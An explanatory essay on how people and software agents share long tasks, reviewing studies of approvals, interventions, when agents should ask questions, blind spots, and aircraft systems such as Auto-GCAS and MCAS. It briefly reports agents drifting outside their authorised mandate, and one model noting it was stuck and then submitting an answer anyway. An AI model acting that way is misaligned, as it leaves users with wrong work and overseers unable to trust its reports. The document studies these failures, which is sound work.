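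## Sharing a long task with a software agent

A *software agent* is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing its own steps, such as opening web pages, filling in forms or editing files. A driver has only seconds to take over from an automated car, but a software agent can usually stop and wait for the user when the next step is unclear. The designer's difficulty is deciding how often it should stop. One request can start dozens of steps, and any of them may settle something the user wanted to decide.

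Suppose an agent needs 40 steps to book a trip and asks the user to confirm each one. At 10 seconds per request, the user spends almost 7 minutes confirming and has to notice the two steps that matter. An agent that never asks saves the user that time but makes both of those decisions itself. The programmer Simon Willison calls the first problem "confirmation fatigue" and wrote in August 2026 that asking people to click "OK" every few steps is "clearly not going to result in safe behavior".

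Any arrangement for asking assumes that the agent will stop when the user tells it to and take only the kinds of step the user has authorised. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, calls such an authorisation a *mandate* and requires that the person can revoke it. Ferreira points out that a capable system can get each step right and still drift outside its mandate, so developers cannot take it for granted that an agent will comply.

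### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the settings. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes Anthropic's study of how users handle these approvals. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, at about 9% of the agent's work steps compared with 5% for new users.

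One reading is that people learn to watch for trouble instead of checking each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives this reading and reports that the longest runs users allow last more than 40 minutes. But some of the change may come from how Anthropic counts. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one when the request appears, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted in The Greek Courier, that part of the shift may come from users adjusting the product to suit preferences for independence. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

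When people do get a request, they nearly always approve it. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an approval rate of 93%, but the same rate could result from careful or careless review. If users read all of 100 requests and refused 7, they would stop every step they objected to, though the agent would interrupt them 93 times unnecessarily. If they read only half, refused 7 of those and approved the rest unread, about 7 more steps that they would have refused would go ahead.

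Some people check an agent's work only after it has finished, or not at all. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 sets of agent-written code changes that projects accepted in May and June 2026, and found no human reviewer on record for 44.3% of them. The developer who ran the agent may still have read the code without filing a review.

### Why people stepped in on 400 web tasks

Usage records show how often people intervene but seldom why. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues asked 20 people to do 20 web tasks each with CowPilot, a browser extension that ran on GPT-4o and highlighted each action before taking it. Everyone was given the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose another ten themselves. Users could pause the agent at any point, take over, and hand control back.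 Guo and colleagues call the resulting 400 records CowCorpus.

The paper reports 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people, which would give people 35% of the total. But it also reports that people averaged 1.6 steps on each of the 200 shared tasks and 0.9 on each of the 200 they chose, which comes to only about 500. The same calculation for the agent gives 2,640, close to the reported total. The paper's separate rates of human involvement, 22% and 16%, also fit the lower count far better, so people probably took about one step in six.

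They stepped in for three kinds of reason:

- **To correct the agent.** It clicked the wrong thing, acted too early, or repeated a useless action until someone broke the loop.
- **To get what they wanted.** Sometimes the agent ignored a stated condition, such as shoes under $100. At other times the user had never stated one. People who asked for toothpaste did not mention a brand until they saw the agent choosing one they didn't want.
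- **To do what the agent could not do reliably.** It struggled with complicated menus and with the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Some people also took over early to prevent a mistake that nobody could undo.

The user and the agent may not be able to settle everything at the start. For example, a user who asks the agent to buy toothpaste may not know that the brand matters until the agent is about to buy one.

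Guo and colleagues then grouped the 20 people by how often and how late they intervened, how many steps they took, and whether they handed control back.

| Style | Interventions | Timing | Handback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Few | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Many | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Hands-off | Almost none | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selective and short | Earlier | Nearly always |

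These styles are useful descriptions but weak evidence that there are four types of user. The grouping method produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and the 20 participants averaged five per group. All the participants were between 20 and 30 years old and familiar with agents.

### Predicting an intervention

If an agent could predict when the user was about to step in, it could stop and ask then, and otherwise carry on. Guo and colleagues trained language models to make this prediction. At each step, the model received the task history, a screenshot, a text version of the page and the agent's proposed action, and had to choose whether to ask the user or continue. People had intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

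| Model | Interventions predicted, of 37 | False alarms | Steps right | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always asks | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% | 0.262 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Gemma, an open model from Google, went from 23.9% of steps right to 85.3%, largely because it asked questions at nearly nine in ten steps before training and rarely afterward. A program that never asks also gets 85.3%. The trained model's timing is a more meaningful result. Half its questions came at the right step, compared with roughly one in five for the two commercial models, though it still missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

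The timing score measures how close the questions came to the moment when the user stepped in. For each intervention it is

score = σ(*c* − 0.2 × sum of *d*²) / σ(1), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *c* is 1 if the model predicted the exact step and 0 if not, and *d* is how many steps early each false alarm came. A model that predicts the exact step with no false alarms scores 1. One false alarm two steps early lowers the score to 0.75, and a second, three steps early, lowers it further to 0.23. As printed, the formula would give 0.68 to a model that never asks, but the paper reports 0, so the actual calculation must include a rule missing from the formula.

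The score also assumes that the user intervened at the ideal step. If a user let the agent ignore a price limit for three steps before stopping it, a question three steps earlier would have helped, but the score penalises asking that early.

Matching the model to the user's style helped in two of the three groups that intervened. In the third, the takeover group, the model trained on hands-on users did better than the one trained on the group's own data, probably because that data contained only 11 interventions.

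### The trial with users

Guo and colleagues put their prediction models into a new version of the extension, PlowPilot, which asked the user only when the model predicted that they would probably intervene. Four of the original 20 participants and 12 new people tried it. On six questions with a seven-point scale, they rated it an average of 36.8% higher than the original group had rated CowPilot. Guo and colleagues describe this as a gain in usefulness, though the questions also covered effort, control and speed. For example, agreement that the agent had saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

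The gain is promising, but the study's design cannot establish its cause. The study did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and the 12 newcomers never used the old one, so they could not compare them. The four who came back may have been the most enthusiastic. Guo and colleagues found no clear difference between returning and new users, but a comparison of 4 people with 12 would detect only a large difference.

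The researchers attribute the gain to the predictions because the rest of the agent was unchanged. But PlowPilot also asked less often than CowPilot, and users might have preferred fewer questions regardless of when they came. The general model from which the personal versions were built had predicted only about one in five interventions. A fairer test would add a third version that asks as rarely as PlowPilot but at random steps.

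### When the user changes the task

Some interventions change the goal rather than the agent's next action. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents adapt to such changes on 165 web tasks, including shopping, using maps and managing code. They split each task into an opening request and a later message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. They sent the later message when the agent was 60% of the way through its original course.

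When a requirement was added, Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, completed the revised task in 55% of cases, and Mistral Large 3 did so in about 23%. Most successes came within 10 actions of the message, and further actions helped little. Agents that never received a correction almost always failed, but agents that were never told a condition had been dropped often succeeded anyway.

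When an update added a requirement, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 44% more text and Opus 8% more, though neither took more actions on average. Waste was generally greatest in tasks that failed with or without the added requirement, where the agent replanned at length.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may cope better. The main comparison is with agents that never received the update, so it doesn't separate the difficulty of being interrupted from the difficulty of the task. The test was also easier in one respect, because no message invalidated earlier work. It is harder for an agent if a traveller changes the dates after it has bought the ticket, and the agent can avoid this problem only by leaving steps like the purchase until late.

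### Working at the same time

People and agents can work on a shared document or drawing at the same time instead of taking turns, and the user can correct the agent's work by changing it directly. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with professional designers in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps.

Their first agent built the design step by step in view of the user, and the 10 designers who tried it liked this. They could see where it was heading without reading an explanation, and one gathered reference pictures for the next section while the agent worked on the current one. But the agent compared the page before and after each step without recording who had changed what. It sometimes misread or reversed a designer's edit, and the designers became reluctant to touch anything.

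The second agent, Cleo, tracked the user's edits and estimated whether each one should change its plan. Twelve designers used it over two days. In 86 of 255 exchanges (about a third), they worked at the same time as the agent. Some finished a part that the agent had not yet reached, and others copied an unfinished piece and developed it separately.

The same edit can call for different responses from the agent. Suppose a designer makes one of six buttons green while the agent is still building the page. She may want the agent to make the other five green, to leave this one to her, or to ignore the change because she is trying out a colour. If the agent guesses wrong, it either spreads an experiment across the page or leaves her to change five buttons by hand. She and the agent lack common ground in Clark's sense, because both can see the green button but only she knows why she changed it.

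Son and colleagues recommend that an agent update the rest of its plan when the user completes part of it, so that the two do not duplicate work. The first requirement is to record who made each change, because otherwise the agent cannot distinguish an instruction from its own earlier output. Their study describes how 12 designers behaved but doesn't compare the finished designs with ones made by taking turns. Changes are also easy to undo in design software. Two parties editing the same bank transfer at once could do more damage, so it is safer for only one to have control at a time.

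### Whether agents notice what they need to ask

Sharing a long task depends largely on the agent recognising when it lacks something only the user can supply. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 tasks, half of them programming and half database queries. In each task they made three to five pieces of information missing, ambiguous or contradictory, creating 1,131 *blockers* in total. Of these, 42% were missing values, as when a query asked for "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Another 36% were ambiguous and 22% were contradictory.

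The agent could ask questions of a person simulated by a language model, which supplied the missing information only if the question was about one of the blockers. The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent's model | Queries, told everything | Queries, had to ask | Programming, told everything | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
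| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

To score the asking itself, Trinh and colleagues combine two rates. *Precision* is the share of questions that concern a real blocker, and *recall* is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. Their measure, Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

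which is low if either rate is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and scores only 14.5%. On database queries, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the blockers and Claude Opus 4.6 about 61%. Just over half of each one's questions were relevant.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models tended to act on a wrong belief, so the option to ask hardly changed their results. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

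The fall in solved tasks makes the agents' questioning look worse than it is, because a task fails if even one blocker remains. If an agent finds each of four blockers with a probability of 0.61, independently of the others, it will find all four in about 14% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has about a 36% chance of finding all four at least once, which is close to Claude's 39.3%. In ordinary work, an agent that cleared up three of four uncertainties would often still be useful.

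Trinh and colleagues also included only blockers that no agent could guess or work out. Real requests are full of gaps that an agent can sensibly fill, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well an agent tells those gaps from real blockers. Its simulated person also always knows the answer and gives it immediately, unlike the toothpaste buyers.

In a further experiment, Claude's recall in finding gaps fell from 61% to 11% when it had only the written request for a database query and could not examine the database. Most gaps became visible only once the work had begun, so agents cannot simply ask all their questions first.

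Training can improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. By themselves, these amounts make a question worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The model also received a final reward based on the share of blockers it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on one kind of task also helped with the other, though each test used only 30 tasks.

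Progress without such training looks slow. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the benchmark, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27.7% of all tasks and its predecessor solved 24.3%, a difference within the margin of error. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in May, still reported a best result of around 30%. Models released since then may do better.

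### Who should lead as models improve

A more capable agent needs less help, so it may rightly involve the user less. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tried to distinguish this justified independence from neglect of the partner. In its game, an agent and a person each control a figure in the same small maze, and the team wins when either figure reaches the exit. Only one figure moves per turn, and the agent decides whether to move its own, tell the person which way to go, or let the person choose. The agent starts two steps closer to the exit in some games, the person does in others, and in the rest they start equally far away.

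Each model first played alone. GPT 5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B solved at least 98% of the mazes, while the older Command R solved 22%. The table shows how often three of the models let the person move first.

| Model | Agent closer | Level | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Qwen's first moves matched those of GPT 5.6 Sol. Averaged over the three situations, Command R involved the person in 42.5% of first moves and GPT 5.6 Sol in 27.5%. The stronger models involved the person mainly when it helped, while Command R did so with little regard to who was closer. Someone who looked only at the averages might still call Command R the better collaborator. To judge how well an agent uses its partner, a team therefore needs to know how well the agent does alone and when the partner has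 something to add.

No model let the person choose the direction of the first move. Giving directions made sense because the agent could see the whole maze and the person could see only the nearby part. It also means that the strong models used the person to carry out their directions. A traveller or a programmer usually knows something the agent doesn't, such as a preference or a fact about the company, and the maze doesn't test whether an agent recognises that. The agent could also see its advantage on the map, while an agent at work has to infer what its user knows.

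The evidence is also limited in other ways. Four of the paper's authors played all 480 games with the agents, and they knew what the study was about. The study tested four models, only one of them weak, so Li and colleagues rightly claim that ability is associated with better sharing, without claiming that ability causes it.

### A rule for stopping to ask

In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew 14 principles from 106 studies. They advise, among other things, that control should shift with the risk, that agents should minimize non-urgent interruptions, and that designers should prioritize preventing serious errors. Designers still have to decide how to apply this advice at each step of a task.

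The first check is authority. If a step goes beyond what the user has authorised, the agent should ask, whatever it expects the answer to be. For any other step, it should stop and ask if

*q* × *U* > *A* + *W*

- *q* is the chance that the user would want something different.
- *U* is the cost of undoing the step, or the whole loss if nobody can undo it.
- *A* is what the question costs in the user's attention.
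- *W* is the expected loss from waiting for the answer.

This version of the threshold for acting or asking has separate terms for reversibility and delay. Suppose an agent is arranging a user's trip to a conference. She has authorised it to spend up to $800, and answering a question takes attention she values at $3.

| Step | *q* | *U* | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
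| Draw up a shortlist of flights | 0.30 | $1 | $0.30 | $3 | Act |
| Reserve a hotel with free cancellation | 0.30 | $5 | $1.50 | $3 | Act |
| Buy a $400 non-refundable ticket | 0.15 | $400 | $60 | $3 | Ask |
| Buy it after she has chosen that flight | 0.005 | $400 | $2 | $3 | Act |
| Buy it when waiting would probably cost $100 | 0.15 | $400 | $60 | $103 | Act, or hold the fare |

The agent is twice as likely to be wrong about the hotel as about the ticket, but it should ask about the ticket because nobody can undo the purchase. Once she has chosen the flight, a second confirmation is just another request to click through. In the last row, buying is better than waiting, but holding the fare may be better than either. If the airline will hold it for $15, the agent can pay that and ask her, at a total cost of $18. Postponing a meeting while its organiser is out of reach works the same way.

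Some reversible steps become hard to reverse later. Suppose an agent reserves a hotel on Monday without asking the user, and free cancellation ends on Friday. If the wrong hotel would cost $200 after that, the expected loss rises from $1.50 to $60. The agent was right to reserve without asking, but it should check with the user before the deadline.

The agent can also save the user's attention by combining questions. Asking about the hotel alone did not justify a $3 interruption. But if the agent has to ask about the flight anyway, adding the hotel to the same message might cost only $1, which is less than the expected loss of $1.50. A good time to send the message is just before the first step that the user cannot undo, when the agent has found most of the gaps but has not yet committed her to anything.

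The least reliable term is *q*, because the agent has to estimate it. For the ticket, asking is worthwhile if *q* is above 0.75%, and no present agent can judge a user's wishes that finely. If it has overlooked a dinner on the evening of arrival, it may put *q* at 0.5% and buy the wrong ticket without asking. HiL-Bench results suggest that such oversights are common. For expensive steps that nobody can undo, a designer should therefore set a minimum *q*, such as 5%, for anything the user has not specified. For the ticket, that makes the expected loss at least $20, so the agent asks.

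Users can add their own fixed limits, such as never paying without permission. The agent will sometimes ask a needless question as a result, but the user can predict when it will stop. Zhu and colleagues report that people adapt to consistent behaviour more easily than to random errors.

The agent's question should state the choice. If it asks "Is this OK?", the user may click yes automatically again. It could instead ask, "The 7.10 flight arrives in time for the dinner but costs $60 more than the 11.40. Which do you want?" so that she knows what depends on her answer. If she doesn't reply, the agent can let the hold on the fare expire, which loses $15 instead of $400.

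## Recognising where the person is likely to err

Software agents often fail to ask for help because they do not detect that anything is missing, and people fail to ask for the same reason. A system that only responds to requests can therefore help someone who feels unsure, but not someone who has a blind spot and feels no doubt.

In the skin clinic, the system would get 120 photographs right that the doctor would get wrong. Suppose she is unsure about 70 of them but confident that the other 50, all of one rare type, are harmless. If she consults the system only when she is unsure, it can correct at most 70 of these errors, however accurate it is.

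Fighter pilots are an extreme case. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, either unaware of the danger or unable to avoid it in time. Some of these pilots have become disoriented and others have fainted under the force of a tight turn, so neither group can ask for help.

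When records show how past cases turned out, a designer can find many blind spots by comparing answers case by case. In the lecture reported by GeekWire, Horvitz suggested that diagnostic systems could anticipate where people are likely to fail, for example by predicting 8 to 24 hours ahead that a patient will need a life-saving intervention. But no such records exist for conditions that neither the person nor the system has worked in before.

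### Finding blind spots before the work begins

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, proposed a method for this situation. In their main example, a program called the agent learns to drive in a simulator that contains cars and trucks but no ambulances. It becomes an excellent driver there but learns to ignore any feature that makes no difference in the simulator, including those that would reveal an ambulance. The human knows how to behave near ambulances but has driven mainly on roads without large trucks. Real roads have both ambulances and large trucks, so the agent and the human each have a blind spot where the other is competent.

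They define a blind spot by the *value* of an action, meaning the total reward that a driver can expect after taking it. A situation belongs to a party's blind spot if the action that party would take is worth less than the best action by more than a set margin. Nobody can calculate this directly for real roads, because nobody has measured the rewards there, so the method looks for indirect signs:

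1. Record the person driving, and train a simple statistical model to predict the person's action from the features of each situation. The features that carry weight in the model are the ones the person appears to use.
2. Predict what the person would do in each situation from the simulator, where the agent has already learned what every action is worth. If the person's predicted action is worth much less than the agent's, label the situation as a blind spot of the person.
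3. Find the features that the person uses and the agent has learned to ignore. In the recorded drives, look for situations where the two would act differently. If one of the ignored features is present, label the situation as a blind spot of the agent. If none is, put the difference down to an error by the person.
4. Estimate how common each party's blind spots are in the real world.
5. Train two predictors on the labelled situations, one for the agent's risk of error and one for the person's.
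6. On the road, compare the two predicted risks in each situation and give control to the party with the lower one. If they are equal, the agent drives.

For example, suppose a truck is close ahead in the simulator. The agent would change lane, which is worth 8 points, and the model predicts that the person would stay in lane, which is worth 3. The difference of 5 exceeds the margin of 2, so the situation is labelled as a blind spot of the person.

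The third step has to separate useful features from irrelevant ones. If trees are green in the simulator and red in the recorded drives, their colour distinguishes the two perfectly but has no effect on how anyone should drive. The method drops the colour because it doesn't help predict the person's actions. It also drops features that duplicate something the agent already uses. For instance, a camera that detects the car ahead may add nothing to a sensor that measures the distance to it.

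### Estimating how common each blind spot is

A simulator can produce as many situations as the designer wants, but people can record only a limited number of drives. If a designer pooled 10,000 simulated situations, 20% of which were human blind spots, with 500 recorded situations, 10% of which were agent blind spots, the data would contain 2,000 human blind spots and 50 agent blind spots. A predictor trained on this data would treat human errors as 40 times as common as agent errors.

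Ramakrishnan and colleagues correct for this by assuming that every real situation is a human blind spot, an agent blind spot or safe for both. Let *h*, *a* and *n* be the shares of these three kinds. The simulator contains only human blind spots and safe situations, and the recorded drives mainly agent blind spots and safe situations, so

*h* / (*h* + *n*) = 0.20

*a* / (*a* + *n*) = 0.10

*h* + *a* + *n* = 1

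The first equation gives *h* = 0.25*n* and the second gives *a* = 0.11*n*. Putting both into the third gives 1.36*n* = 1, so *n* is about 73%, *h* about 18% and *a* about 8%. Human blind spots are therefore a little over twice as common as the agent's, and the method resamples the training data to match.

This works only if the simulator and the recorded drives each contain a realistic proportion of difficult situations. Engineers often fill a simulator with difficult traffic to give a program practice. If trucks would cause trouble in only 5% of ordinary situations instead of 20%, the same equations give about 5% human blind spots and 10% agent blind spots, which would make the agent's errors the more common kind.

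### Results in two simulated games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on the driving task and on a game of catching fruit. In the fruit game, the agent had trained on red and blue fruit of a single size, so it had learned to ignore size. The human had seen only blue fruit, some large and some small. The agent's blind spot was therefore large blue fruit, and the human's was small red fruit.

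In both games, the team earned far more reward than either party alone. It did almost as well as a comparison program that had learned when each party should act from experience in the test world itself. The driving results fell as ambulances became more common, because sometimes so many surrounded the car that no safe action remained.

Without feature selection, the system took the red trees for a sign of danger to the agent, gave the human control all the time, and did no better than the human alone. When the researchers made the human act at random some of the time, the team did worse but still did better than either party alone. It also beat the comparison program, which had learned to work with a human who made no random errors.

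However, the "human" was a second program, trained in a world without trucks or red fruit. It drove near trucks as though they were not there, because its training had given them no importance. A real driver who has avoided trucks still sees them, and may slow down or keep well back. Recordings from truck-free roads can't show this, so the second step would have to guess how the person behaves in the situations where the guess matters.

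Control also passed between the person and the agent instantly and as often as the risks changed, whereas real drivers need seconds to take over. The method doesn't cover situations where both have a blind spot and neither should be in control. It also assumes that the agent acts perfectly in the simulator. If the agent repeatedly makes a mistake there, the method will label a person who drives correctly as wrong.

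The recordings may also leave out the errors that matter. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an earlier paper by five of the same six researchers, compared different ways of learning about an agent's blind spots from a helper. Corrections of the agent's own actions were informative, but demonstrations sometimes never reached the situations where the agent would go wrong. Similarly, if a driver avoids difficult junctions, the recordings won't show any errors the driver would make there.

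### Agreeing with people to keep their trust

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) argues that training a system to be strong where a person errs can backfire. Such a system may do badly on cases the person handles well. The person then sees it contradict them where they are confident, trusts it less, and ignores it when they need it.

They turn this into a simple model of behaviour. When people are confident, they keep their own answer. When they are unsure, they follow the system with probability *r*, where

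*r* = 1 − share of confident cases on which the system disagrees with them

An invented example shows the resulting trade-off. Suppose a person working alone gets half of the unsure cases right.

| System | System right on unsure cases | Disagrees on confident cases | *r* | Team right on unsure cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the unsure cases | 80% | 40% | 0.60 | 68% |
| Compromise between the two | 70% | 5% | 0.95 | 69% |
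| Separate model for each kind | 80% | 5% | 0.95 | 78.5% |

The compromise gives worse advice than the first system, but the team does slightly better because people follow the advice more often. The last row is the proposal by Amin, Yin and Khanna, which trains one model to agree with people where they are confident and another to be right where they are unsure. For each case, the system shows the answer from the model with the higher confidence, so it doesn't need to measure the person's confidence.

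They tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. People alone got 65.1% right.

| System | System alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained for the unsure cases | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
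| Two models, chosen by their own confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The pair of models produced the best team, but the pair alone would have scored 7.5 percentage points higher than that team. The arrangement therefore does not achieve complementary team performance, although two of the weaker systems in the table do. It makes sense only if the person has to make the decision for a reason other than performance. The comparison is also uneven because the pair has two neural networks and each of the other systems has one. The researchers stopped training each network early to leave room for a human contribution.

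The team results are also simulated. The researchers collected 4,644 answers to 500 pictures, used them to predict how people would answer the remaining pictures, and assumed that people would trust and follow advice as the model describes. Real people may react differently to a system that contradicts them and turns out to be right.

A more basic weakness of the proposal is that it teaches the system to agree with people in their blind spots, where they are confident and wrong. In the clinic, the system would learn to classify the rare marks as harmless because the doctor does. She might then take its agreement as independent confirmation, although it only repeats her judgement. Aligning with confident people may get their attention in other cases, but it leaves these errors uncorrected or makes them harder to notice.

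*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) explores the opposite extreme. One of its prompts gives a language model a summary of people's forecasts and instructs it to estimate their error and adjust by double that amount. This makes sense if someone then averages the model's forecast with theirs. When people put an event at 60% and the model's best estimate is 50%, it answers 40%, and the average is 50%. But the 40% would mislead anyone who read it alone, so a system built to cancel people's errors should not also serve as their adviser.

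### Silence, a warning, a second look or an override

A system that predicts an error can stay silent, warn the person, make them look again before continuing, or act itself. Suppose hospital software estimates the probability *p* that a doctor has entered a dose by mistake, and that a mistake that reaches the patient does 100 units of harm.

| Response | Mistakes it prevents | What it costs | Expected loss |
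|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | None | Nothing | 100*p* |
| Warn | 40% | 1 each time | 60*p* + 1 |
| Require a second look | 70% | 4 each time | 30*p* + 4 |
| Change the dose | 95% | 50 if the doctor was right | 50 − 45*p* |

With these invented values, the software should stay silent below 2.5%, warn up to 10%, require a second look up to about 61%, and change the dose only above that. The range for a second look is wide because a second look gives the doctor a chance to catch a mistake and leaves the decision with her.

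If the person cannot respond, warnings and second looks don't help, and the system can only act or do nothing. Acting then becomes the better option at about 34% instead of 61%. This applies to a pilot who has fainted, and to anyone who would need more time to understand a warning than the situation allows.

Warnings also lose their effect if too many are false. Suppose 10 prescriptions in 1,000 are mistaken, and the software detects 9 of them but also flags 50 correct ones. Only 9 of its 59 warnings, or 15%, are justified. If the doctor starts to dismiss warnings and they prevent only 10% of mistakes, a warning is no longer the best response, however likely a mistake is. The software should stay silent when the probability of a mistake is below about 6% and require a second look when it is higher, though doctors may learn to click through these checks as well.

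Current models are still unreliable at judging when to speak. *EgoArgus* (2026) tested vision-language models as assistants that must decide whether someone needs help. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest errors overall but gave the most false alarms in harmless scenes. Qwen3.5-Plus gave few false alarms but missed more cases in which it should have helped, especially where safety was not at stake. The smallest model, InternVL3.5-4B, had the worst timing, particularly when safety was at stake. More capable models made fewer errors in total, but even the best one did not have the right threshold for stepping in.

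### Pulling up at the last moment

Ground-collision warnings have almost eliminated controlled flight into terrain among large airliners, but not among fighters, helicopters and small private aircraft, according to NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System*. Fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, so warnings based on height above the ground go off when nothing is wrong. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that such false warnings led pilots to turn the systems off.

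The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and gives control back once the danger has passed. Its designers' first aim was to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, their second was not to impede the mission, and their third was to avoid a collision.

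To meet the second aim, the designers had to learn when pilots would accept an automatic recovery. Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The tests led to a single rule for every aircraft. A recovery should begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground. At 250 metres a second, an aircraft covers 375 metres in that time. The same 1.5 seconds must also allow for all the errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted manoeuvre.

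Waiting this long makes the pilot's intention much easier to judge. Ten seconds earlier, a pilot diving towards a hillside may be making a deliberate attack run. In the last 1.5 seconds, almost no pilot who knew the situation would choose to continue, so a continued dive is more likely to be a mistake, and the system doesn't have to work out what the pilot is thinking. The delay also means that the system doesn't interfere with competent pilots until they would be pulling up anyway.

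According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. In one case, a student fainted during a hard manoeuvre, the system began to pull up, and he regained consciousness in time to pull harder himself. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a similar count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and some of the pilots might have recovered unaided in the last second, but an unconscious pilot could not have responded to a warning.

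We also can't tell from the figures whether pilots now take more risks. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects the system to step in every time may fly more aggressively. The display adds to this concern because a pilot in combat could use it to judge how close to the ground they can fly. It shows two arrowheads that move towards each other as an automatic recovery approaches, which helps pilots anticipate it.

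### MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner also moved the controls without a request from the pilot, but for a different purpose. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. MCAS was not designed to detect pilots' mistakes.

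In the original design, a false reading from one sensor could repeatedly activate MCAS, according to a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee. A failed sensor set it off in two crashes within five months of each other. The crashes killed 346 people (House Transportation Committee, 2020). The pilots had been flying correctly, and the system kept acting against them.

Boeing had relied on pilots to correct such a fault, following official guidance that they would respond within three seconds (AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). But CBS News reports that Boeing had data as early as 2012 showing that one of its test pilots needed more than ten seconds in a simulator to diagnose and counter an unexpected activation. Airline pilots had even less chance of a quick diagnosis. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee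 Report* records that they did not know about MCAS and that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for it.

| | Auto-GCAS | MCAS as first built |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for acting | Position, terrain map and predicted path | One angle-of-attack sensor |
| When it acts | Just before a collision becomes unavoidable | When the sensor reading is too high |
| What happens next | It returns control | It could activate again and again |
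| What the pilot can see | Arrowheads that close as a recovery nears | No indicator |

The corrected design moves MCAS towards the left-hand column. Boeing's *737 Updates* states that the system now compares two sensors, activates only once, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counteract with the control column alone. If each sensor gave a false high reading on one flight in 100,000, and the two failed independently, both would do so on one flight in 10 billion. Real failures are less independent, because ice can affect both sensors at once. The second sensor can also make MCAS unavailable when it is needed, because the computer cannot always tell which of two conflicting readings is right.

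### The dispute over the last word

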